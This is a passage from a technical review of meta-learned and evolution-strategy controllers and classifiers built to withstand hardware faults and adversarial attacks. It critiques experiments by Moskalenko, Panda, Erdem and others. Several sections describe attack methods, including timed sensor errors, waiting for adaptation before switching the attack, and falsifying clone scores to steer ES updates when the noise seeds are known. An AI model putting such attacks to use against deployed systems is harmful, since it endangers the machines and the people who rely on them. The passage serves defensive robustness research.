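For a controller, the inner loop would use the most resources. The classifier needs 160 labelled images for its 40 gradient steps. A robot that took the same 40 steps and ran 20 episodes for each would need 800 episodes to adapt once, whereas the Minitaur used 50.

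### Absorption and recovery in the same figures

Moskalenko also reports accuracy under each disturbance as a measure of absorption. Multiplying R by P₀ gives the average accuracy during adaptation, and comparing the two shows what adaptation contributed:

| Test and training | Before the disturbance | Under the disturbance | Average while adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate 0.6, fault training | 92.8% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
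| Fault rate 0.6, gradient meta-training | 93.1% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| Fault rate 0.6, ES meta-training | 93.1% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Attack level 10, attack training | 92.8% | 75.9% | 76.2% |
| Attack level 10, gradient meta-training | 92.7% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Attack level 10, ES meta-training | 92.7% | 83.5% | 85.2% |

At the highest fault rate, the faults initially hurt the two meta-trained networks equally, but the ES network performed better in the end because it recovered more. Under the strongest attack, the ES network lost much less accuracy at first but gained only 1.7 points on average while adapting, compared with 5.5 for the gradient version.

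Adapting made the fault-trained network perform worse. Its R, the average over the 40 steps, was 0.831, compared with 0.863 if it had not adapted. The specialists' average fell below their starting accuracy in six of the eight tests. Gradient meta-training has an advantage of about 5 points over specialists that adapt, but only about 3 over specialists that do not. Some of the reported gain therefore comes from adaptation harming the baseline, perhaps because the step size suits the meta-trained tuners but not the specialists.

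The task-change figures are hard to reconcile with the set-up. An R of 0.981 over 40 steps means the total shortfall in accuracy was only 0.76 of one step at full accuracy. An untrained output layer for ten new classes would start near 10%, and the first four images can cover at most four of those classes, so the network would have had to reach almost its full accuracy within two or three steps. Perhaps P₀ was not the accuracy on the old task, or the output layer had been prepared in some way before the count began, but Moskalenko does not explain this.

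### What a flipped bit does

Computers usually store a weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Flipping one of the last digits of the weight 0.05 barely changes it. Flipping the sign gives −0.05, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 · 10³⁷. The harm from random flips therefore comes mainly from the few that change a weight by a large amount.

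Moskalenko defines the fault rate as the share of weights in which one random bit flips. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a rate of 0.1 would flip a bit in roughly 1.1 million of them. In about 35,000 of those it would be the highest exponent bit, which would make the weights enormous. The unprotected network kept 90.2% accuracy at this rate and 75.4% at 0.6, even though a network with that many enormous weights could hardly classify anything.

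The later study *Resilience-aware MLOps for resource-constrained AI-system* (Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the fault rate differently, which would make more sense of this. In that study, a fault rate of 0.1 means one flipped bit in each of 10% of the weight tensors, the arrays that hold a layer's weights. A ResNet-18 has about 60 such arrays. If the 2023 tests worked the same way, a rate of 0.6 means fewer than 40 flipped bits in the whole network, rather than six million or more. The network would then have withstood a few random memory errors, which is useful but much less impressive than surviving damage to most of its weights.

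Moskalenko made the training faults harsher than the test faults by targeting the weights with the largest gradients, to which the loss is most sensitive. The test faults hit random weights. This is a reasonable way to prepare for accidental errors, but none of the tests included an attacker who chooses which bits to corrupt.

### How strong the test attack was

The CMA-ES search was probably a weak attack, because the unprotected classifier kept a surprisingly high 74.8% accuracy at attack level 10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes the usual test for the same architecture and dataset, in which the attacker knows all the parameters and may change each pixel by up to 8. The attacks include PGD, which repeats small gradient steps, and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Undefended classifiers typically lose nearly all their accuracy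 to repeated gradient steps of this size, and the CMA-ES search was allowed larger changes.

The attack comes from *Adversarial robustness assessment* by Kotyan and Vargas (2022), who wanted a test that works on any classifier, including those without gradients. They also set the levels 1, 3, 5 and 10. A classifier counts as safe at a level only if the attack never succeeds there, and they report that all the networks and defences they examined were vulnerable at every level. The attack can therefore be demanding, but its strength depends on how long the search runs.

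Moskalenko does not state the length of the search. In two of the 2024 studies, the group limited it to ten generations to save computing time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to search. For that number, the usual CMA-ES rule gives 28 candidates per generation, or 280 queries over ten generations. The search by Ilyas and colleagues typically needed thousands of queries, but it used larger images and had to produce a specific wrong label.

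The evaluation did not include a gradient attack, though one would have been easy to add because the classifier is differentiable and the training already used FGSM. The results therefore show resistance to a short black-box search but give little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who knows it. Adaptation also relies on correct labels for 160 images. Someone would have to supply these during an attack, and the attacker could respond to the adapted network with new images.

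Some of the attack figures are also inconsistent. At level 10, the gradient version has an accuracy of 77.7% and an R of 0.897 in one table, but 80.7% and 0.907 in another, for what appears to be the same test. If the higher accuracy is used, the average advantage of ES under attack falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points. The ES network's accuracy is also higher at attack level 1 (93.5%) than on clean images (92.7%), and higher at fault rate 0.1 (93.3%) than without faults (93.1%). Random faults might improve a network slightly by luck, but an attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The 93.5% and 92.7% figures may therefore come from different images or different stages of adaptation.

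### Whether the evolution strategy earned its lead

The lead of 1.3 to 1.6 points is small and also uncertain. Moskalenko averaged over 100 disturbances and reports standard deviations of R no greater than 1.0 for faults and 1.1 for attacks, presumably in points. That is precise enough to distinguish two trained networks. But Moskalenko applied all 100 disturbances to the same trained network, so the standard deviations don't show how much the result would change if the meta-training were repeated with different random numbers.

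The small number of noise vectors is a reason for caution. With one per outer step, the whole training explored 233 directions. In the widest blocks of a ResNet-18, which have 512 channels, an ordinary layer leading from a tuner's 256 channels back to 512 has at least 131,072 weights, or about 560 for each direction explored. By comparison, Gajewski and colleagues used 10,000 clones for each update of a smaller network. Even if many of the weights are redundant, it would be surprising if such a sparse search reliably beat exact gradients.

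The evolutionary version maximises R itself, while the gradient version minimises a loss after adaptation and improves R only indirectly. This difference could affect the results. Several training runs of each version, with σ reported, would show whether the effect is larger than the noise in the search.

### Medical images and a smaller network

In *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system*, Moskalenko and Kharchenko (2024) applied the evolutionary method to skin lesion images, using ResNet-18 and MedViT-T, a transformer for medical images. Practice tasks had five classes instead of ten, which halved the adaptation to 20 steps. The study on resource-constrained systems used MobileViT, a compact transformer, on CIFAR-10 with 40 adaptation steps.

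Both studies imitated a system's working life. They split the test images into four parts, with no disturbance in the first and a stronger one in the last. After each part, the system learned from the correct labels of the 10% of images about which it was least certain. These are the accuracies without and with meta-training:

| Network | Disturbance | First disturbed test, without | First disturbed test, with | Last test, without | Last test, with |
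|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin images | Faults | 65.2% | 72.2% | 62.3% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, skin images | Attacks | 68.3% | 73.5% | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| MedViT-T, skin images | Faults | 67.2% | 74.2% | 63.3% | 73.1% |
| MedViT-T, skin images | Attacks | 70.5% | 74.2% | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| MobileViT, CIFAR-10 | Faults | 80.2% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| MobileViT, CIFAR-10 | Attacks | 72.0% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 88.9% |

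The gains are larger than those over specialists in the 2023 study, but the baseline is weaker because it was trained without faults or attacks and had no tuners. Some of the improvement may therefore come from exposure to disturbances during training, an effect that neither study tested separately.

On new tasks, R for the medical ResNet-18 rose from 0.68 to 0.80 with blood-cell images and from 0.74 to 0.82 with tissue images. MedViT-T improved less, from 0.66 to 0.71 and from 0.71 to 0.74 respectively. Moskalenko and Kharchenko suspect that the tuners do not suit transformers well. These tasks were less unfamiliar than those in 2023, because meta-training had already included five-class practice tasks from the same blood-cell and tissue collections. For MobileViT, R rose from 0.751 to 0.830, a gain of 7.9 points, which the paper reports in relative terms as 10.5%.

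Both studies added a stage in which the system estimates its own uncertainty and can hand doubtful images to a person. With those images counted as errors, better estimates raised the medical ResNet-18's accuracy in the last fault test only from 73.9% to 74.7%. The group's earlier design in *Model and Training Method of the Resilient Image Classifier* instead falls back on a more general class.

Moskalenko and colleagues also let MobileViT adapt without labels. When its prediction for an image is uncertain, the system makes several altered copies of the image, averages its predictions for them, and adjusts the tuners to make the averaged prediction more confident. In the first disturbed test, this raised accuracy from 86.0% to 92.0% under faults and from 80.5% to 85.0% under attack. These gains are among the largest in the study, and they came from adaptation at test time, not from the evolution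 strategy.

However, the MobileViT tables need checking. In the last two tests, eight accuracies under faults match those under attack to three decimals. Such different disturbances are unlikely to produce the same eight numbers, so one set may be a copying error. The last row of the table above depends on these accuracies.

### Networks that skip part of their computation

Moskalenko, Kharchenko and Semenov (2024) changed the method more thoroughly in *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System*. They dropped the tuners and gave each block a gate, a very small network that determines from the input whether the block runs. The outer loop used gradients or the Reptile rule instead of clones. During adaptation, the system updated only the blocks that had run, which reduces computation on a small device.

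The training loss was

L = L_CE + 2 L_usage.

L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_usage is the average squared gap between the share of images for which a block runs and a target share. With a target of 0.6, the meta-trained ResNet-110, a network with 110 layers, needed about 312 million operations per image in the fault tests instead of 510 million. The values of R at this target were:

| Network | Disturbance | Ordinary training | Trained on that disturbance | Meta-training |
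|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Faults | 0.791 | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| ResNet-110 | Attacks | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.917 |
| ResNet-110 | New task | 0.805 | – | 0.988 |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | Faults | 0.788 | 0.949 | 0.979 |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | Attacks | 0.759 | 0.844 | 0.923 |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | New task | 0.759 | – | 0.935 |

Skipping some blocks saved computation and slightly improved R, but skipping too many reduced R. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest that the gates switch off vulnerable or irrelevant parts of the network. Compared with using both kinds of adaptation, R under faults and attacks was 1.9% to 3.1% lower with labels alone and 9.7% to 11.7% lower without labels, so most of the recovery depended on someone providing correct answers.

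The headline gain of 24% for ResNet-110 under faults compares meta-training with ordinary training. Accuracy under faults rose by only 2.9 points, from 87.0% to 89.9%, so nearly all the gain arose during adaptation. Here too, adaptation seems to have harmed the baseline. Without skipping, the ordinary network scored 87% on clean images and 85.1% under faults, but its R of 0.774 implies that it averaged only 67% while adapting. Without adaptation, its R would have been about 0.98, roughly the same as the meta-trained network's 0.973.

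The paper is also unclear about its test conditions. It gives the fault rate as 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another. It gives the number of adaptation steps as 20, but its formula gives 40. Without skipping, three of the five accuracy and R values under faults are identical to those of the 2023 ResNet-18 at a fault rate of 0.3. The two networks differ greatly in depth and clean accuracy, and the paper does not mention the match. Until someone repeats the experiments independently, the 2024 results only weakly confirm the earlier ones.

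### Object detection from drones

The group's recent work is closer to moving machines. In *Resource-Efficient, Robust, and Adaptive Object Detection in UAV Imagery*, Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) built a detector that finds vehicles in drone images. It keeps the gates, the tuners and the label-free adaptation. They trained it for robustness on images with artificial patterns that imitate disturbances such as haze and compression errors. Neither meta-training nor an evolution strategy appears in the abstract.

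They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right objects in the right places. A detector without gates scored 0.74 and processed 10.6 images per second on a small processor. Adding gates raised the score to 0.77 and the speed to 17.8 images per second, and adding pattern training and adaptation raised the score to 0.82. When they trained on one collection of drone images and tested on another, gates and adaptation raised the score from 0.54 to 0.60, and pattern training raised it to 0.66. The detector identifies objects below the drone but does not steer it, so the tests do not show how detection errors would affect the flight.

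## Attacks on a controller's observations and on its adaptation

Evasion attacks are harder to withstand in control than in classification because a controller's mistake moves the machine and so affects the next decision, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next. Unlike a fault such as a broken motor, an attacker can watch the controller adapt and change the attack in response. Adaptation also relies on scores or examples that an attacker could falsify.

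### How small errors add up

The one-gain plant shows how errors carry over. Suppose the controller receives the reading y = x + e, where an attacker chooses e anywhere between −ε and ε. With a healthy actuator and the command u = −ky, the plant follows

x' = (1 − k)x − ke.

At k = 1, each step removes the old error completely. Only the latest false reading matters, and the plant never ends up more than ε from its target. At k = 1.9, the plant overshoots and keeps 90% of each swing. A constant false reading still shifts it by only ε in the end. But if the attacker reverses e in time with the swings, each push adds to the last and the error builds up to 19ε. For gains between 1 and 2, the largest lasting error is

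ε · k / (2 − k).

Independent random errors with standard deviation s do much less damage, leaving the plant with a typical error of √(k/(2 − k)) · s, or about 4.4s at k = 1.9. A controller that copes well with noisy sensors in training may therefore do badly against an attacker who times errors of the same size.

In the earlier example, meta-training for a single adaptation step produced a starting gain of 2. At that gain, an attacker can add 2ε to the error at every step, or 100ε over 50 steps. Until the controller adapts, it is far more vulnerable than a controller with the best fixed gain of 1.2.

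### An attacker who waits for the adaptation

Now let k = 1 and give the controller a second parameter, an offset c that it subtracts from the reading. The next error is then x' = c − e. If a faulty sensor always reads ε too high, adaptation sets c = ε and the error disappears. An attacker can imitate this fault until the controller has adapted, and then switch to e = −ε. The error becomes 2ε, twice what it would be without adaptation.

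ES-MAML's objective does not cover this case, because the disturbance T stays the same during adaptation and afterwards. Against an attacker who responds, the relevant score is the worst one that any permitted e can now produce:

min over e of F(U(θ, T), e).

A designer could train for this by computing a new attack on each adapted clone before its final score. That takes extra gradients or queries for every clone and still prepares the controller only for attacks the training procedure finds.

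### Drones that must avoid collisions

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, tested a meta-learned controller against manipulated observations. Their simulated drone flies to a target while avoiding moving obstacles. It observes the relative positions of the target and the nearest obstacle, as well as the obstacle's velocity. Its actions set its heading, how strongly the target attracts it and how strongly the obstacle repels it. Real drones could get such positions from ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their locations. These broadcasts are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an attacker can fake them.

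The test used eight obstacles and two kinds of attack. The PGD attack took 50 small gradient steps and could change each observed value by up to 4 or 5. The other attack imitated false GPS signals by shifting the drone's position by 0.05 units at every time step. For scale, the drone starts about 13 units from its target and has a protective radius of 1.5 units.

Panda and colleagues call their policy antifragile, meaning that it should improve under stress. They first trained the drone together with an opponent that interfered with its commands. They then adjusted the critic, a second network that predicts the future score of each action. The critic's error is the reward plus its prediction for the next moment, minus its prediction for the current one. They trained the critic until its errors under a slightly stronger attack had nearly the same distribution as its errors under a mild one.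 The adjusted critic then became the reference for the next level, and they repeated the process in steps of 0.25 up to an attack magnitude of 4. They call this adaptation, although it all takes place before the test.

The competing meta-learned method extends first-order MAML, which omits second derivatives. Each training task is an attack of a different magnitude, and a separate network generates the false observations. In a later version of the paper, Panda and colleagues report using five tasks with magnitudes from 0 to 5, five inner steps and 100 meta-training episodes.

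These are the average rewards, where values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | PGD, magnitude 4 | PGD, magnitude 5 | False position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-trained | −49.4 | −47.8 | −60.1 |
| Plain DDPG, no protection | −52.9 | −50.6 | −71.2 |
| Trained on observation attacks (SA-MDP) | −55.7 | −54.4 | −363.1 |
| Meta-learned on observation attacks | −59.0 | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| Opponent sometimes takes over the commands (PR-MDP) | −74.3 | −72.5 | −248.0 |
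| Opponent's commands blended in (NR-MDP) | −89.0 | −73.2 | −307.1 |

The curriculum-trained policy came first in every column and the plain policy second, ahead of all the remaining policies that had been trained for adverse conditions. Under PGD, the curriculum-trained policy led the plain policy by only about 3 points, with standard deviations of around 10. Its lead was clearer with the false position, at 11 points.

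The meta-learned policy did worse than the plain one in all three tests, and far worse with the false position. This is some, but not strong, evidence against meta-training on observation attacks. A hundred meta-training episodes may have been far too few, since ES-MAML used thousands for a single update. The description of the test also includes no adaptation before scoring, and skipping it would put any form of MAML at a disadvantage. The paper's text and table also give different rankings. According to the text, the meta-learned policy slightly outperforms SA-MDP under PGD, and both do better than PR-MDP and NR-MDP with the false position. In the table, SA-MDP outperforms the meta-learned policy under PGD, and with the false position the meta-learned policy does better than SA-MDP but worse than PR-MDP and NR-MDP.

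Two results cast doubt on the attacks. Five of the six policies scored better at magnitude 5 than at magnitude 4, even though an attacker allowed the larger change can always choose the smaller one. Either the search missed the worst observations or the differences are noise. Oddly, shifting the position by 0.05 units also did much more harm than changing every value by up to 4. The shift may accumulate, since 0.05 per step comes to 25 units over a 500-step episode.

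The 2025 results also don't include test scores without an attack, so they can't show how much performance each policy lost under attack, how much the protection reduced performance in ordinary flight, or whether any policy improved under stress.

The reward is also a poor guide to safety, because it combines closeness to obstacles with route length. Panda and colleagues note that the meta-learned and SA-MDP policies had fewer conflicts but took inefficient paths. In the 2025 version, the reward's collision term is even positive inside an obstacle's radius, and the later version reverses its sign. Panda and colleagues report over 30% fewer conflicts for the curriculum-trained policy, but the detailed safety comparison covers only plain DDPG. For a drone that must avoid collisions, comparing the curriculum-trained and meta-learned policies by number of conflicts would have been more useful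 than comparing them by reward.

The later version adds an attacker that uses the drone's state to choose false satellite positions that steer it towards obstacles. Most policies still reached the target, and the one trained with a curriculum needed the fewest steps at every traffic density. Panda and colleagues list tests with independently trained seeds as future work, so its advantage could partly come from one good training run.

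### False readings combined with false commands

In the drone study, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which had trained against interference with their commands, did worse than unprotected DDPG when the attack was on the observations, so this training seems to have hurt. That is plausible, because even in the one-gain plant, preparing for one kind of error can push the gain in the wrong direction for another. Lowering the gain from 1 to 0.5 reduces the effect of random errors in the readings from 1 to 0.58 times their size, but it raises the effect of random errors in the plant's response to commands from 1 to 1.15 times their size, because the controller corrects them more slowly.

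Erdem (2025), in *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations*, studied both kinds together on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, spinning a hinge with a robotic finger, and running as a two-legged cheetah. The attacker is a second network, trained in alternation with the controller to lower its reward. It sees the true state of the machine but not the controller's parameters. If κ and η are the largest permitted changes, and p and q are the attacker's outputs between −1 and 1, then

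s̃ = s(1 + κp) and ã = a + ηq,

where s̃ is the false observation and ã the command that the machine carries out.

On the healthy one-gain plant with k = 1, the false reading leaves an error of at most κ|x|, which shrinks as the plant approaches the target, whereas the false command can leave an error of up to η at any distance. Because the observation attack multiplies the reading, it cannot alter a reading of zero or reproduce the constant shift in the drone study.

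Erdem trained agents on one type of attack and tested them on the other, at five magnitudes from 0.05 to 0.25. The losses reported here are relative to an agent trained on the type being tested. Robustness rarely carried over. On the cheetah, agents trained on observation attacks lost at most about 14% under command attacks, while those trained on command attacks mostly lost between 30% and 94% under observation attacks. Because the losses are not relative to an unprotected agent, they don't show whether training on the wrong type is better or worse than no protection.

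For mixed attacks, an attacker with a single set of outputs tended to target mainly the observations. Erdem therefore gave the attacker separate outputs for observations and commands and weighted the two equally in training. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with no attack and with this balanced attacker. The largest permitted changes were 0.05 for the pendulum and finger and 0.10 for the cheetah.

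| Training | Pendulum, no attack | Finger, no attack | Cheetah, no attack | Pendulum, attacked | Finger, attacked | Cheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 933 | 931 | 919 | – | – | – |
| Random noise | 760 | 873 | 827 | 193 | 15 | 518 |
| Command attacks | 930 | 917 | 921 | 793 | 17 | 880 |
| Observation attacks | 929 | 975 | 909 | 441 | 12 | 720 |
| Balanced mixed attacks | 932 | 886 | 908 | 922 | 798 | 915 |

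Mixed training reduced performance in normal operation by about 5% on the finger task and less on the other two. It helped greatly on the finger task, where an agent trained on either type alone had almost no defense against the mixture. Training with random noise prepared the agent poorly for attacks and also lowered its scores without an attack.

The value of training on a single type of attack depended heavily on the attacker. Under the simple attacker, agents trained on command attacks scored 197, 31 and 593 on the three tasks, while those trained on observation attacks scored 913, 486 and 787. Agents trained with random noise also did better than those trained on command attacks, scoring 734, 249 and 731. This fits the losses of PR-MDP and NR-MDP in the drone study, though the noise here was applied to both observations and commands.

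Averages can also hide how a controller fails. The pendulum score of 197 has a standard deviation of 394, almost the largest possible for that average on this scale, so the controller must have almost fully succeeded in about a fifth of the trials and scored close to zero in the rest.

Mixed training still had an advantage in these tests because each agent trained on mixed attacks faced only the mixed attacker it had trained with. Against attacks on observations alone or commands alone, the balanced version beat the simple version on all three tasks. The largest gap was on the pendulum under observation attacks, where the balanced version scored 932 and the simple version scored 679.

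The drone controllers learned with DDPG and its variants, and Erdem's agents learned with PPO. These methods all use gradients, so the results do not show how a controller trained with perturbed clones would respond to false observations. The earlier two-sensor example gives some reason to doubt that such training would make a controller more robust to them, because the evolution strategy did not select for the controller that was less sensitive to a false reading.

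### Poisoned examples

An attacker can alter a finished controller's observations, which is an evasion attack, or corrupt the data from which the controller learns, which is poisoning. A controller that keeps learning in service remains vulnerable to poisoning. Badly adapted parameters stay in place after the attack ends, whereas an evasion attack does harm only while it lasts.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, studied attacks on adaptation in image classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, not in controllers. Their attacker knows the whole trained system and slightly alters some of the examples the classifier is about to learn from, but not the images it later has to label. They tried the attack on MAML, on a network that reads the examples as a sequence, and on a meta-learner that compares each new image with the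 examples of each class.

The attacker does not know the later test images, so the search maximises the adapted classifier's loss on the unaltered examples and relies on the damage carrying over to new images. Xu and colleagues report that the attack easily broke the meta-learners. Altering examples of one class could even ruin recognition of another. Changes to pictures of dogs, for instance, made the classifier fail on cats, and checking only the cat examples would not have revealed the attack.

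For a robot, the corresponding data are the adaptation episodes and their scores. An attacker who could falsify the Minitaur's motion-capture measurements while it adapted could leave it with a bad gait. Restoring the starting parameters would undo the harm, if someone noticed that the adapted gait was worse.

### Falsified rewards during meta-training

An attack on the outer loop can affect every later adaptation, because each one starts from the outer loop's result. In *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lei and Zhu (2022) considered an attacker who has broken into the training system and intercepts the rewards from the simulator. The attacker leaves the choice of tasks unchanged but multiplies the rewards in the sampled episodes by a factor δ, within a fixed limit. The attacker wants training to produce a starting point that adapts badly later, when the rewards are genuine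 again.

They distinguish attacks on the rewards used for adaptation, on the rewards that score the adapted controller, and on both. If the scoring rewards are multiplied by δ = −1, the outer loop maximises failure, which they regard as trivial. Attacking only the inner loop has a subtler effect. Multiplying all the rewards in a policy gradient by δ multiplies the gradient by δ, so the controller practises adapting with an inner step size of αδ but later has to adapt with α.

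In the one-gain example, this can erase the benefit of meta-training for the damaged plant. With an inner step size of 0.5, a step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − δ on the healthy plant and by 1 − δ/4 on the damaged one. If the attacker sets δ = 4, which preserves the sign and order of the rewards, the damaged plant appears to recover completely from any starting gain, while the healthy one overshoots unless the gain is already 1. Meta-training then settles at k = 1 instead of 2. In service, one genuine step brings the damaged plant's score only to −0.14, the same as without meta-training.

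Li and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Their attacker needs the sampled episodes and the current policy, but not access to the simulator or additional episodes. They prove that it can approach a locally optimal attack in a number of iterations that grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. In their experiments, small manipulations significantly worsened the learned policies. They also found that training against such an attacker could make meta-learning more robust.

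### What a false score does to an update from clones

Their analysis concerns policy gradients, but the effect on perturbed clones is easy to derive. Suppose the attacker adds c₊ to the score of one clone and c₋ to that of its mirror image. The two-sided estimate then changes by

(c₊ − c₋)g / (2σ).

Multiplying both scores by δ multiplies the estimate by δ, as with policy gradients. On the damaged plant, with g = 1 and δ = −1, an inner ES step moves the gain from 1 to 0.75 instead of 1.25, and the score falls from −0.25 to −0.39. Positive factors are less dangerous here, since repeated steps with g = 1 still reach the right gain for any δ between 0 and 8. Above 8, each step overshoots further than the last.

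Falsifying one score of a pair can reverse a step. In the same example with σ = 0.2, the better clone scores 0.2 higher, and lowering its score by 0.4 changes the estimate from 0.5 to −0.5. With σ = 0.02, the difference is only 0.02, so lowering the better clone's score by only 0.04 changes the estimate by the same amount. A small perturbation scale therefore makes the update easier to falsify, just as it made the update more sensitive to noise.

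Unlike random noise, an attack need not average out over many pairs. An attacker who knows the noise vectors can raise the scores of clones that lie in a chosen direction and lower those of their mirror images. If w is a unit vector in that direction and no score may change by more than c, the average push along w is

(c/σ) · E|g·w| = (c/σ) · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8c/σ.

This push does not shrink with more pairs or depend on the number of parameters. With σ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, it is 0.08, enough to override any weaker true slope along w. An attacker who cannot see the noise vectors can still scale the scores or add random errors, but cannot aim the update in this way. Parallel ES systems therefore need to protect their shared random seeds as well as the scores.

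Replacing scores with ranks removes the effect of positive scaling. It does not help against δ = −1, which reverses the order. Small falsifications of the scores can also still swap the ranks of clones whose scores are close.

In hill climbing, a candidate with a greatly inflated score wins its round. If it keeps that score in later rounds, no accurately scored candidate can replace it, and the search is stuck for the rest of the adaptation. Running the current best candidate again in each round would correct this, but it would take one more episode per round.

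## Which disturbances to train on

In the drone tests, policies trained against false commands did worse under false observations than a policy with no protection, so training on the wrong disturbances can reduce performance. Meta-training maximises an average score, and the disturbance distribution sets which situations count towards that average and by how much.

### The choices in a disturbance distribution

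The designer first chooses the types of disturbance to train on, and different types may need different starting parameters. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tested two learning methods, PPO and SAC, that continued training after simulated faults. When the fault corrupted the observations, PPO ended up with higher scores if it discarded its old parameters. Discarding them did not help when only the robot's dynamics had changed, and SAC did better with its old parameters after an actuator fault. A single set of starting parameters for both sensor and actuator faults may therefore work poorly for one of them.

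The magnitude of the training disturbances has an upper limit, because training on faults that no controller can overcome wastes episodes. In the one-gain plant, for example, the score is −1 at every gain when the actuator has b = 0.

Designers can easily set the fault frequencies by accident. A quadruped with 12 motorised joints has one healthy state, 12 ways to lock one joint, 66 ways to lock two and 220 ways to lock three. If the simulator picks one of these 299 cases uniformly at random, almost three quarters of the training is on triple faults, and the healthy robot appears about once in 300 draws. If it first picks the number of locked joints, from zero to three, with equal probability, the healthy robot gets a quarter of the training. Both shares are lower than in service, where the robot is healthy most of the time.

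*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of physical properties can teach a policy the wrong patterns. Moskalenko avoided combinations by using one disturbance type per outer step, but a robot can face several disturbances at once, such as a worn motor and a slippery floor.

When a disturbance begins also matters. Simulators commonly draw new properties at the start of an episode and keep them fixed, so the controller never trains on a motor failing mid-stride. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that robot arms did better when the variations changed at every frame than when they changed once per episode. The variations were in things like lighting and camera position, so the result only suggests that the same may hold for faults.

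The designer also has to hold some disturbances back for testing. A held-out disturbance can lie between the magnitudes used in training, lie beyond them, combine familiar faults in a new way, or be a new type of fault. Only the last three test whether the training helps with disturbances the designer did not anticipate.

### Domain randomisation and caution

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many variations of the simulator and then keeps its parameters fixed. It maximises

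E_T[F_T(θ)],

where meta-training maximises E_T[F_T(U(θ, T))]. The two can share a disturbance distribution and differ only in whether the controller adapts before it is scored.

A frequent complaint is that such policies become too cautious. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a wider range covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and may produce a more conservative policy. The policy tends to choose actions that are safe across the whole range, even on a machine that could perform better.

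In the one-gain example, the range of b determines whether the best fixed gain is too high or too low for the healthy plant. When b was 1 or 0.5, the best fixed gain was 1.2, which is too high. If b is instead 1 or 2, because some actuators are stronger than expected, the best fixed gain is 0.6, and the healthy plant keeps 40% of its error at each step. So a policy becomes cautious when the range includes machines that respond more strongly than the normal one.

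The experiments support the complaint only in part. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of variation for a humanoid. The error in forward speed was lowest with the intermediate range (0.20 m/s), higher with the wide one (0.27 m/s) and highest with the narrow one (0.35 m/s). *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found a similar pattern on simulated tasks, where narrow randomisation often helped and widening it further could reduce the gain.

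In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced a pendulum while its mass, inertia and actuator speed varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 varied test episodes, the policy trained with randomised properties scored 643, while the one trained with fixed properties scored 440. The randomised policy had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, which *GzDRL* attributes to conservative learning. But the two policies trained under different conditions, and the gap is small compared with a standard deviation of more than 130, so it is weak evidence of conservative learning.

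*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports one simulated comparison in which policies trained with randomisation were faster. Two such policies averaged 2.58 and 2.74 m/s, while a policy that trained and ran without randomisation averaged 2.41 m/s. On the physical bicycle, policies without randomisation vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

### Three rivals with the same kind of preparation

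Three studies sampled disturbances during training, much as ES-MAML does, but none of their controllers adapts by comparing the scores of clones. *Meta reinforcement learning for robust quadruped locomotion under joint failures* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2026) used gradient steps to adapt a simulated four-legged robot. *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a quadrotor to infer changes in its dynamics from recent flight data. *Learning to Adapt* (Cao, Shen and Quan, 2026) used gradient steps on a simulated pendulum, car and drone. The results show what rival methods can achieve with this kind of training, but they are not evidence for evolution strategies.

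| Study and machine | Varied in training | Severest test | Adaptation at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, quadruped | 0 to 3 of 12 joints locked, five kinds of terrain | 6 joints locked | 200 time steps of data, then 5 gradient updates |
| Zhou and colleagues, quadrotor mass | 16 masses between 250 g and 500 g | 550 g | Inference from recent data, fixed parameters |
| Zhou and colleagues, quadrotor rotor | One rotor with 10% to 50% less thrust | 60% in simulation, about 70% in flight | Inference from recent data, fixed parameters |
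| Cao and colleagues, pendulum | Mass 0.5 to 2.0, length 0.5 to 2.0, friction 0.2 to 0.8 | Mass 3.0, friction 1.0 | Gradient updates |
| Cao and colleagues, drone | Mass and inertia within 50% of normal | Both at 1.5 times normal | Gradient updates |

**Locked joints.** The quadruped first walks for 200 steps, or four seconds. A network summarises this experience and uses the summary to weight different parts of the controller, which gradient steps then adjust. During meta-training, after the controller has adapted to a fault, Wu and colleagues add noise (σ = 0.01) to eight copies of the adapted parameters and give the better-scoring copies more weight in the update, which still uses gradients. ES-MAML adds its noise before adaptation. Adding it afterwards favours adapted controllers that tolerate parameter noise.

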